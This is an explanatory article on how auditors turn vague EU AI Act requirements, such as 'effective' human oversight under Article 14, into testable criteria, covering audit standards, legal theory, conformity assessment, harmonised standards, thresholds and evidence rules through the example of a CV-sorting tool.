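# How auditors turn vague AI requirements into testable criteria

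## Why do AI laws leave auditors so much to decide?

An auditor checks an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against requirements that somebody else wrote. "Assessor" is a broader term that also covers companies that judge their own products. Laws and technical standards for AI now contain many requirements, and a lot of them depend on words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". These terms are vague in the sense that applying them to a case takes a judgement that the text does not supply.

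The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains many vague terms. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, with "appropriate" interface tools.

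Suppose two competent auditors examine the same CV-sorting tool under that clause. The first reads the design documents, confirms that recruiters can override any ranking, looks at the training records, finds a warning about over-reliance in the manual, and passes the tool. The second has working recruiters use the tool, slips 20 deliberately bad rankings into an ordinary day's work, and finds that they catch 14. The clause sets no threshold, so he can't tell from it whether the tool passes. The first auditor checked controls, which are procedures and documents whose existence she could confirm. The second ran a test, which measures what the system or its users actually do. Both could defend their choice of method under the clause.

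Human overseers are supposed to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, and to understand what the system can and cannot do. Specialists have not settled how to test for either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands enough, and that procedures for testing compliance will be complex to develop.

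### The parts of an audit

Accountants have had to write down what a sound audit consists of, and their vocabulary also works well for AI audits. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets rules for audits of things other than past financial accounts, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law. Put simply, such an audit has a subject (the thing examined), a criterion (the benchmark the auditor compares it against), evidence (the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion), and a conclusion. The IAASB distinguishes how much evidence there is from how good it is.

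An auditor may use a criterion only if it is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A relevant criterion gives a result that helps the report's intended readers make decisions, and a complete one leaves out no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions. The IAASB considers a criterion reliable if different auditors in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results with it. The word "effectively" alone is not a reliable criterion, as the two audits of the CV tool show. The IAASB says that "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria.

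When a law prescribes the criteria, the IAASB presumes them suitable unless there are indications to the contrary. An auditor who uses the bare wording of Article 14 as the criterion therefore starts with that presumption, but has good reason to doubt it. Auditors usually deal with this by writing more specific criteria under the legal wording. The IAASB allows criteria made for a single audit, provided that the result does not mislead the report's readers and that those readers can see the criteria. It also tells auditors to consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias there is in applying them. An auditor may instead narrow the job to the part of the subject for which suitable criteria exist. If neither approach works, the auditor should turn the job down unless a law obliges them to take it, in which case they may not claim in the report to have followed ISAE 3000.

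Even with good criteria, auditors still have to use judgement. In one of the IAASB's examples, a company has complied with nine provisions of a law and breached a tenth. Whether it complied with the law as a whole is a matter of professional judgement, which may depend on how significant the tenth provision is and how it relates to the other nine. As a safeguard, the auditor documents the work fully enough for an experienced outsider to understand the significant judgements. A reviewer can then see why the auditor reached a conclusion, but a second auditor could still reach a different one.

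### Why legislators write like this

Two older arguments imply that even careful legislators would leave gaps. Hasty drafting or political compromise may also explain some of the gaps in AI laws.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why general rules leave some cases undecided in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general words their open texture. Rules of interpretation cannot remove it because they consist of general words too. Hart's deeper point was that nobody should want a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance. Lawmakers do not know what cases will come up, so they have not fully decided what they want. Until a child arrives with the toy car, nobody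 has weighed the child's pleasure against the quiet of the park, and a rule that fixed the answer beforehand would settle the question without considering what was at stake.

In July 2026, EU legislators banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. A system built for other purposes stays outside the ban if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Auditors still have to work out how much of a reduction is sufficient.

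*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the view of Hart's critic Lon Fuller that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself, even in clear cases. If Fuller is right, an auditor always has to consider a rule's purpose, not only in borderline cases. Article 14 states its purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. That purpose counts against an override button that no recruiter ever has time to press, but it leaves open how much risk may remain.

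Hart also described two ways legal systems cope, and the AI Act uses both. Legislators can set a very general standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, have a rule-making body specify what it means for each industry, and delay penalties until that body has finished. Or they can leave people to strike a reasonable balance, as the law of negligence does with "reasonable care", and have a court decide afterwards whether they did.

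The second argument is about cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide a rule's content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 90 km/h, while an adjudicator decides a standard's content afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. (The technical standards that engineers write are closer to Kaplow's rules.) Rules typically cost more to create, but standards cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the words mean before acting and the adjudicator has to do so again. People are also more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

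If a rule costs *R* more to write than a standard, and each use of the standard costs *s* more than each use of the rule, the rule becomes the cheaper choice after roughly *R*/*s* uses. With invented numbers, a precise oversight test that cost €2 million to develop and saved each provider €50,000 would pay for itself at 40 providers. The Act will surely bind more than 40 companies, so more precision than Article 14 offers would pay off if one test suited them all. But a test built around recruiters would be of little use for exam scoring or robot-assisted surgery, and writing a separate rule for each kind of system means paying *R* many times, with fewer uses to recover each payment.

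Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed that content is. This matters for auditing because someone other than the legislator can later give a vague clause very detailed content.

### Who fills in the content under the AI Act

The Act follows the pattern of EU product law. It sets essential requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. While the Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to draft harmonised standards (technical specifications that support an EU law) on these subjects. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, puts it forward for citation in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, Article 40 of the Act gives providers who follow it a presumption of conformity,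 which means authorities must treat their systems as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

This is roughly Hart's rule-making body, except that experts from industry, academia and civil society write the rules instead of officials. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, objects that large corporations can dominate the process because the Act's wider consultation of stakeholders is not binding.

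Harmonised standards may also leave part of the decision to the provider. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), cautioned that it might be impossible to prescribe oversight measures, or accuracy metrics and thresholds, for every high-risk system. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the JRC expected the standards to set out how a provider should choose and test its measures.

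Before the system goes on sale, someone must then show that it meets the requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Article 43 determines who carries it out. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider does it alone. Article 43(2) covers points 2 to 8 of that annex, which include hiring, education and credit, and prescribes "internal control" without a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state designates to carry out conformity assessments). Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the essential requirements, and verifies that the system's design and development process is consistent with that documentation. The company that sells the CV tool therefore decides both what "effectively" means and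 whether the tool meets that standard.

Biometric systems, in point 1 of the annex, are the exception. If the provider has applied harmonised standards, Article 43(1) lets it choose between internal control and a notified body. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 43* page indicates that a provider that has not applied them in full must use a notified body. AI inside products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I follows the procedure in those laws.

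| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (hiring, exams, credit and others) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I (for example medical devices) | Depends on the product's own law, which may let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system | 2 August 2028 |

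In Recital 125, legislators justified keeping outsiders' role small by citing the current experience of professional certifiers in product safety and the different nature of the risks involved. This reasoning is partly fair, since someone who has spent a career certifying lifts may have little idea how to look for discrimination in a ranking of job applicants. But the requirements are no easier to interpret when the provider interprets them instead, and the provider has a greater stake in the answer. That leaves Hart's other technique, correction after the fact, which falls to the authorities that supervise the market.

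The dates in the table reflect a postponement of the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard had come out by then (EN 18286, on quality management), and the rest were still in development. When the European Union amended the Act, it cited the late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. It also noted that timely support would reduce the risk that interpretations would diverge between member states. Delaying the duties until somebody has filled in their content is close to what Hart described. The delay also means that no provider has yet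 had to complete a high-risk assessment under the Act, so evidence about how assessors use their freedom has to come from other regimes.

### Six points of discretion

Discretion is the range of interpretations, measures, thresholds and verdicts that an assessor may choose from without breaking a rule. An assessor of the CV tool has discretion at six points.

An auditor first has to decide whether to assess the software alone or the software together with the recruiters at a particular deployer, the company that uses it. The provider controls only the software, but the recruiters do the overseeing. The auditor also has to decide whether "effectively" requires that recruiters are able to step in or that they actually catch mistakes. An obvious measure for the stricter reading is the share of bad rankings caught, but a recruiter who overrides everything would catch every bad ranking. Also counting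 the good rankings wrongly overridden would give a different picture of the same recruiters.

The threshold is the score that separates a fail from a pass. The recruiters caught 70% of the planted rankings, and an auditor could defend a threshold of 60% or 80%. The strength of the evidence is a separate matter. If each planted ranking counts as an independent trial, 14 catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 85% (a 95% confidence interval). With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. An auditor with a 60% threshold could therefore be fairly sure of a pass after the larger test but not after the smaller one, even though the score is the same.

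Finally, the auditor has to combine the findings into a verdict. The recruiters might have done well overall but missed most of the rankings that pushed older applicants down the list. This is like the IAASB's case of nine provisions and a tenth, and the auditor could pass the tool, fail it or attach conditions. Even with only two defensible options at each of the six points, and any combination possible, there would be 64 different audits of this one tool, or 32 if a standard fixed only the threshold.

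## How does a vague clause become a criterion that can be tested?

Auditors make these choices in a rough order, because each one limits the options for the next. They read the clause, define the concept behind it, split the concept into sub-requirements, choose indicators, set thresholds, and decide how much evidence is enough and then how to combine the results into a verdict. They can also return to an earlier step. For example, an auditor who finds that a test would cost too much may narrow the definition.

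Auditors have often had to turn vague requirements into testable criteria themselves. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people who audited AI systems for 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Many said they had no clear standard tests or metrics even for a common problem like algorithmic bias. They often wrote their own frameworks, software and report templates.

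*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), which draws partly on a newer interview study with 35 auditors, also reports a lack of harmonised metrics. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of whole AI systems and found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, so criteria varied significantly across the studies.

### Reading the clause

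EU lawyers have three common methods for interpreting a provision. Literal interpretation goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation by the surrounding text and related law, and purposive (or teleological) interpretation by what the provision is for.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, is a voluntary code for companies that develop models like the ones behind chatbots. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities for "systemic" (very large-scale) risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies all three methods to this measure. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, which means that a duty should not burden anyone more than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, which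 favours a reading that gives the provision practical effect. The paper also compares the measure with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the analysis into a detailed checklist.

Each method could produce something to check. Read literally, "define and allocate" requires two things, so a provider that describes the four responsibilities but assigns them to nobody has met only half the requirement. In the surrounding text, Measure 8.2 also requires the provider to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The purpose of assurance is presumably to have someone other than the risk's owner check how the owner is managing it, so giving both jobs to one manager would defeat that purpose. A very small provider might reply that proportionality allows it to combine some roles, a dispute that the methods clarify but don't settle.

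*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. A provider that meets every item in a code therefore has a good argument that it complies, but no legal presumption.

Drafters can also tie a vague word to a standard that changes over time. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that "appropriate measures" will often mean at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. An auditor can identify the best current practice more easily than they can decide what is "appropriate", but they will have to check again as practice changes.

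For the CV-sorting tool, all three methods favour a demanding reading of "effectively". In ordinary speech, oversight is effective if it works. Article 14 also deals with automation bias, which would be odd if an override button were enough, and the article's purpose is to reduce risk to people. An auditor might therefore decide that recruiters must actually catch mistakes. The weaker reading, that recruiters only need to be able to step in, is still defensible because Article 14 binds the provider, who doesn't manage the recruiters.

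### Fixing the concept

"Catching mistakes" is still vague, and people from different professions will make it precise in different ways. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) gives the example of robustness. An engineer assessing it will pick a benchmark and a passing score, while a lawyer will ask what Article 15 requires the provider to do, given the state of the art. Each would struggle to judge whether the other had done enough.

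Social scientists have met this problem for decades, because they measure things like democracy that nobody can observe directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme by the political scientists Adcock and Collier to the evaluation of AI. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which also explains how the concept shows up in things that people can observe.
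- An indicator is a measure of those observable things, with a procedure for scoring it.
- A score is the result for a particular case.

In the CV example, "effective oversight" is the background concept. The auditor might systematise it by counting a mistake as caught if, before anyone rejects the applicant, the recruiter moves them to within five places of where two experienced colleagues would have ranked them without the tool. The auditor could instead have counted only the mistakes that lost someone an interview, or included applicants whom the tool ranked too high. These definitions would give the same recruiters different scores for the same day's work.

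Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to finish this step before they build any test, so that arguments about the definition stay separate from arguments about the measurement. This also lets more people take part. A group that represents job applicants, for example, can have a view on what counts as a mistake without knowing any statistics. If the definition appears only in the test code, the group will probably never find out that somebody chose it.

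### Splitting it into sub-requirements

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's full set of duties for high-risk systems into testable criteria. It groups the duties under eleven high-level requirements. Seven follow the principles for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group published in 2019, such as transparency and accountability. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper then splits the eleven requirements into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 checks.

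Each check has a named source. Many come from international standards or from an audit manual by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. Others come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Buscemi and colleagues used because companies already have working procedures for it. Where these sources did not specify a technical check, Buscemi and colleagues used influential scientific papers. They also classed every check as a control or a test, and by whether it targets the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

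One path through the scheme starts at Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness. It leads to the requirement "technical robustness and safety", then to the sub-requirement "accuracy and uncertainty", and then to a check on whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. This check is a test of the model and comes from the ISACA manual.

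Of the 66 checks, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests, and none of the tests concerns human oversight. Some of the 13 look more like controls. One is to "verify that fairness metrics are applied across protected groups", and another is to examine whether the company conducts adversarial testing. An auditor could answer yes to both without looking at any results.

Buscemi and colleagues explicitly allow other ways of splitting the Act's duties for other contexts, sectors and levels of risk, and they don't present their list as the definitive interpretation. Splitting a duty can also add to it. For example, their check for an independent ethics committee or officer comes from a UNESCO recommendation that is not binding, so a different team could reasonably leave it out.

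They tried the mapping on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some checks needed a lot of reinterpretation. For example, the check for bias in data, which most readers would take to be about groups of people, became a check that the examples of attacks were balanced so that detection performance was representative. The case study shows that engineers can fill in the mapping for a real product, but not whether the product would pass, because the mapping has no thresholds and no rule for reaching a verdict.

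*MARLA*, by several of the same researchers and a colleague at the European AI Office, is more cautious still. The name stands for Map, Assess, Report, Learn and Adapt, five stages through which national authorities and EU institutions learn from individual assessments and eventually change the guidance or the law. Buscemi and colleagues do not say how to map or test any requirement, because they wanted to avoid fixing methods too early. They admit that the result "prescribes nothing at the point where the real difficulty lies". The 2025 mapping is more useful to an auditor with a system to assess next month, while MARLA is more useful to a regulator who wants to learn from 500 such assessments, provided that the auditors wrote down their choices.

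*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets a stricter test for the sub-requirements. Each must be a verifiable or observable condition that lets the auditor form an unambiguous opinion about whether the system meets it. This is hard to achieve. One of the framework's own criteria for New York City's law on hiring algorithms is that a company's risk assessment "shall demonstrate appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", which still relies on the vague word "appropriate".

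Vague verbs cause similar problems. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a US standard for validating software that compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. Jin and colleagues read five validation reports from four laboratories against the standard and found that all five could pass as compliant while falling short of the standard's own goals. One reason was the standard's instructions to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which laboratories can do with little or no testing. The researchers deliberately chose the most permissive reading, and only one of the five reports claimed to follow the standard. The study therefore shows what the wording allows but doesn't measure how often an official assessor would accept that reading.

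### Choosing indicators

An indicator is a proxy for something that nobody can observe directly, and it can be a poor one. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that uses an applicant's average salary over the past three years to measure "employee quality". Salary is precise and easy to collect, but it reflects existing pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups, so the tool's ratings of applicants reflect those gaps too.

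*Measurement and Fairness* (2019), by Jacobs and Wallach, applied construct validity, a term from social science, to mismatches of this kind. A measure has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the concept it is meant to measure. Nobody can look up the true amount of "effective oversight", so an auditor has to collect indirect evidence. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds, several of which give the auditor of the CV tool something specific to do.

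Content validity requires the measure to cover all the relevant parts of the concept, so the planted bad rankings should include every kind of mistake the tool is known to make. To check convergent validity, the auditor would compare the scores with another measure of the same thing, such as a later review of the recruiters' real decisions. Discriminant validity would be in doubt if the catch rate mostly reflected how often a recruiter overrides the tool for any reason. The auditor can also test a hypothesis that is almost certainly true, such as that recruiters catch fewer mistakes when they have less time. If halving the time per applicant leaves the score unchanged, the score probably measures something else.

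The DNA audits show how a test can omit part of what it should measure. Before the software runs, an analyst estimates how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can badly distort the result. Two of the five audits that Jin and colleagues read instead used the true number, which the laboratory knew because it had mixed the samples. In a New York audit that used analysts' estimates, the analysts underestimated the number of contributors for 25 of the 40 five-person samples. Testing with the true number measures only the software, but the result a court receives also depends on the analyst's estimate.

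With AI, an auditor can now draft scoring rubrics and produce 50 candidate measures of oversight in a morning. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper about economics research, argues that choosing the right measure still depends on theory and knowledge of the setting.

### Setting thresholds

Buscemi and colleagues report in *MARLA* that experts have not agreed on what score for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability amounts to compliance in a given context. *MARLA* advises assessors to decide at the mapping stage whether to judge compliance by a numerical benchmark or by structured expert judgement, and to document that choice. Over time, standard-setters could learn from these records how assessors have judged compliance.

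Schiff and colleagues report that several auditors built their own models to improve accuracy or reduce bias, then let the client decide which thresholds or models to use. This approach has some merit, because trading accuracy against fairness is not a purely technical decision. But it also means that the company being audited chooses the standard it must meet.

An auditor could instead work backwards from the harm. Suppose an employer receives *N* applications a year, the tool misranks a share *e* of them, and recruiters catch a share *c* of those mistakes. Then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) applicants suffer a mistake that nobody corrects. If at most *M* such cases are acceptable, the recruiters' catch rate has to be at least

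*c* = 1 − *M* / (*N* × *e*).

With invented figures of 10,000 applications, a 2% error rate and at most 40 uncorrected mistakes, recruiters must catch at least 80% of the tool's mistakes. If the tool misranks only 0.5% of applicants, the same limit of 40 requires them to catch only 20%, which is one reason to doubt that a single catch rate could suit every tool. The lower threshold also reopens the question of what counts as oversight, since some people would say that recruiters who miss four mistakes out of five are not overseeing anything, however few mistakes the tool makes.

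The law does not set *M* either. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", which is also vague. But *M* is a number of people, which is easier to debate sensibly than a catch rate. The auditor might also avoid choosing *M* by requiring that applicants fare no worse with the tool than they do with recruiters who work without it.

### Deciding what evidence is enough

The 2024 *Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes two ways to gather evidence. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system or interviews the people it affects. In indirect verification, the company does the testing and the auditor checks its work, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Indirect verification costs less when a company has hundreds of algorithms and its own audit team, but direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

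A criterion may also require evidence that nobody has to produce. Under the DNA standard, test samples must represent the range of cases that the laboratory intends to analyse. This requirement is fairly clear, but the standard does not require laboratories to state that range, and none of the four did, so Jin and colleagues had to accept general assurances that the software was fit for its purpose.

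When the evidence is a sample, the auditor also has to decide whether an inconclusive result passes or fails. With an 80% threshold, the recruiters who caught 14 of 20 planted rankings fall short at 70%, but their 95% interval runs from 48% to 85%. An auditor who requires the whole interval to lie above 80% would fail the tool, while one who fails a tool only when the whole interval lies below 80% would pass it.

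The strict rule gives providers a reason to pay for bigger tests. If *t* is the threshold and *p* is the share that recruiters catch in the test, the number of planted rankings they need in order to pass is roughly

*n* = 3.84 × *t*(1 − *t*) / (*p* − *t*)².

Recruiters who catch 90% of the planted rankings would need about 62 of them to clear an 80% threshold, and recruiters who catch 85% would need about 246. The lenient rule instead encourages a provider with a weak product to test as little as possible. An auditor who adopts this rule should at least set a minimum sample size in advance.

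### Combining results into a verdict

Under the 2024 framework, a system complies only if it meets every criterion. This rule is simple and stops a company from making up for a serious failure with good paperwork elsewhere. But the more tests there are, the more likely a sound system is to fail one by bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of failing each test this way, and the tests are independent, it has a 49% chance of failing at least one of 13. An auditor can keep the rule and reduce this risk by running larger tests or allowing a retest.

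Adding or averaging scores avoids the problem, but a good overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the auditor plants 200 bad rankings, 40 of which push older applicants down the list. The recruiters catch only 16 of those 40 but 152 of the other 160. They have caught 84% overall, which clears the threshold, even though they missed 60% of the rankings that hurt older applicants.

An assessor can also decline to give a single verdict. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use a "maturity matrix", a rubric for judging how well an organisation follows best practice at each stage of a system's life and how good the results are. They tried it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early evidence that it picks up problems specific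 to each system. Such a rubric helps an organisation that wants to improve, but a regulator deciding whether a product may stay on the market would still have to choose a passing level.

For the CV tool, the auditor might set the following criterion, using numbers that don't come from Article 14. In ordinary working conditions, recruiters must correct at least 80% of planted misrankings before anyone rejects the applicant, both overall and for older applicants separately, and overturn no more than 5% of correct rankings. The test must be large enough for the 95% intervals to lie above the 80% minimum and below the 5% maximum.

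## How much do the EU's harmonised standards settle?

Instead of inventing a minimum such as 80%, an auditor can look for one in a harmonised standard. By October 2026 the European Commission had cited only EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management, so no standard that gives a presumption of conformity covers human oversight yet.

### From request to citation

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write AI standards. The European Commission amended its original request for these standards in 2025, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides about JTC 21's work, gives August 2026 as the new deadline. The slides attribute the slow progress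 to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards.

Experts in JTC 21's working groups write a draft and agree on it by consensus. The national bodies then open the draft to public enquiry and vote on it. Anyone interested can comment during the enquiry. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, a second vote, called the "formal vote", normally follows on the final text. The Commission then reviews the standard and decides whether to cite it.

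Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21. They explain the Act to the experts and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not draft standards. The Commission considers that it may check whether a standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law, but may not otherwise interfere with its technical content.

Citation brings a standard close to being law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over rock fill, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Court may interpret it. If a standard uses the word "appropriate", judges can therefore end up deciding what it means there too. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

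### What EN 18286 covers

JTC 21 got approval to start work on the quality management standard in October 2024. According to adamleonsmith's blog post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the draft was out for enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which gave it legal effect, to 14 October 2026, two years after the project was approved.

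The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. "Quality" has an unusual meaning here. The draft that went to enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains that it can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. A quality management system is then the set of procedures a company uses to make sure it complies. That definition is sensible, but it assumes that someone already knows what compliance involves, including when the CV-sorting tool's oversight is "effective".

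The same thing happens with proportionality. Article 17(2) lets a provider adapt its system to its size, and the draft's introduction allows this as long as the system still provides "the degree of rigour and level of protection required by applicable regulatory requirements". A company with eight employees that wants to know how much rigour is enough therefore has to go back to the Act.

Annex ZA sets out how the standard's clauses relate to the Act's requirements. An auditor should read it first, because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*, which the European standards organisations share with the Commission's reviewers, requires such an annex to match clauses to legal requirements "with no ambiguity or need for interpretation" and to name the relevant risks that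 the standard does not cover.

The standard was meant to cover Article 17 comprehensively. The headings of the October 2025 draft follow that article closely, with clauses on a strategy for regulatory compliance, verification and validation, data management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. The standard also has to connect with Article 11, which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation. But a good procedure for writing the documentation does not improve the system it describes. Similarly, Article 17 requires the quality system to include risk management, but how much risk is acceptable falls under Article 9.

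If the maker of the CV tool follows EN 18286 in full, authorities must presume that its quality management meets Article 17. That presumption does not help decide whether it would be enough under Article 14 for recruiters to catch only 14 of 20 planted mistakes.

The standard can still help the auditor. Article 17 requires a provider to state which technical specifications it will apply and, where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement in full, how it will comply instead. The provider of the CV tool must therefore write down its approach to oversight, which the auditor can ask to see. This is a control, in the terms of the last section. It confirms that the company has made a choice, and an auditor who thinks the choice is poor at least has something specific to criticise.

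### The standards still to come

Only EN 18286 met the August deadline. The table lists what each standard needs to make more precise.

| Subject of the standard | Article of the Act | Wording to make precise | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | "Proportionate" to the provider's size | Cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | 9 | "Acceptable" remaining risk | In development |
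| Datasets and bias | 10 | "Sufficiently representative" data | In development |
| Logging | 12 | "Appropriate" traceability | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | An "appropriate" level of each | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | An "appropriate" level | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How an assessor should proceed | In development |

Progress has been uneven. adamleonsmith reported that the experts had reached consensus on a draft about logging by October 2025, but the quality management draft reached the enquiry first.

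The table omits human oversight because no title in the Council's slides mentions it. But it is one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards, according to the list reproduced in the Longterm Wiki. The standard most likely to cover it is EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". An earlier title for the first part of that framework named human oversight together with logging and transparency, but recent titles do not.

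A title has no legal effect, so the change need not mean that JTC 21 has dropped the subject. Once the framework is published, its own Annex ZA will show which paragraphs of Article 14 it covers, if any. It might cover the interface tools people use to oversee a system, but not whether those people catch mistakes. A provider would then have a presumption of conformity for the override button, but would still have to show by other means that it meets the rest of Article 14.

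### Should a standard contain the threshold?

The Commission's reviewers will use the checklist to assess the finished standards, and two of its criteria are hard to satisfy together when a legal term is vague. Criterion 1.2.14 requires a standard to be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". The standard may offer options only with a clear, objective and reproducible rule for choosing between them. Criterion 1.2.15 requires the standard to avoid interpreting legal requirements.

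The last section's formula for the catch rate that recruiters need depends on *M*, the acceptable number of uncorrected mistakes. A standard could include this formula and satisfy criterion 1.2.14, since two auditors with the same inputs would get the same threshold. But somebody has to choose *M*. The provider's choice could be arbitrary, and if JTC 21 sets *M* at 40 in the standard, it has decided what "acceptable" means in Article 9, which looks a lot like interpreting the law.

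The conflict may be milder than it first appears. The checklist's examples of forbidden interpretation are modifying a legal requirement and suggesting that only some requirements are valid. Putting a number on a vague word arguably does neither. Engineers routinely do this for physical products, for example when a standard limits how hot a surface can get. They can base that limit on measurements of the temperature at which skin burns. *M* is harder to set because no measurement shows how many job applicants may fairly lose an interview to a software error.

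Critics made this point before JTC 21 had finished any drafts. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the real rule-making to happen in standardisation, and objected that standards bodies had little experience with fundamental rights. In *The European Approach to Regulating AI through Technical Standards* (2024), Gornet and Maxwell doubted that technical standards could settle how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, a question normally left to courts and public authorities.

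*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) compares three ways for standards bodies to handle hard moral questions. If they answer the questions themselves, they lack democratic legitimacy. If they only write down what everyone already agrees on, the hard questions pass to AI developers, and the standard creates a false sense of safety. Laux and colleagues prefer standards that set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with a better claim to decide have the information to do so.

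This is the argument for process standards, which prescribe how to test and report but not what result is good enough. For the CV tool, such a standard might require the provider to plant at least 200 bad rankings in ordinary working conditions and publish the share of bad rankings that recruiters catch and the share of good ones they wrongly overturn, but it would not set a pass mark such as 80%.

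A process standard is open to the objection that the provider of a CV tool assesses itself. If the provider publishes a catch rate of 55% and declares this effective, the standard gives nobody grounds to say that the provider broke a rule. Disclosure works best when somebody reads the numbers and can act on them. An employer choosing between two tools might do so, but job applicants usually can't choose which tool ranks them.

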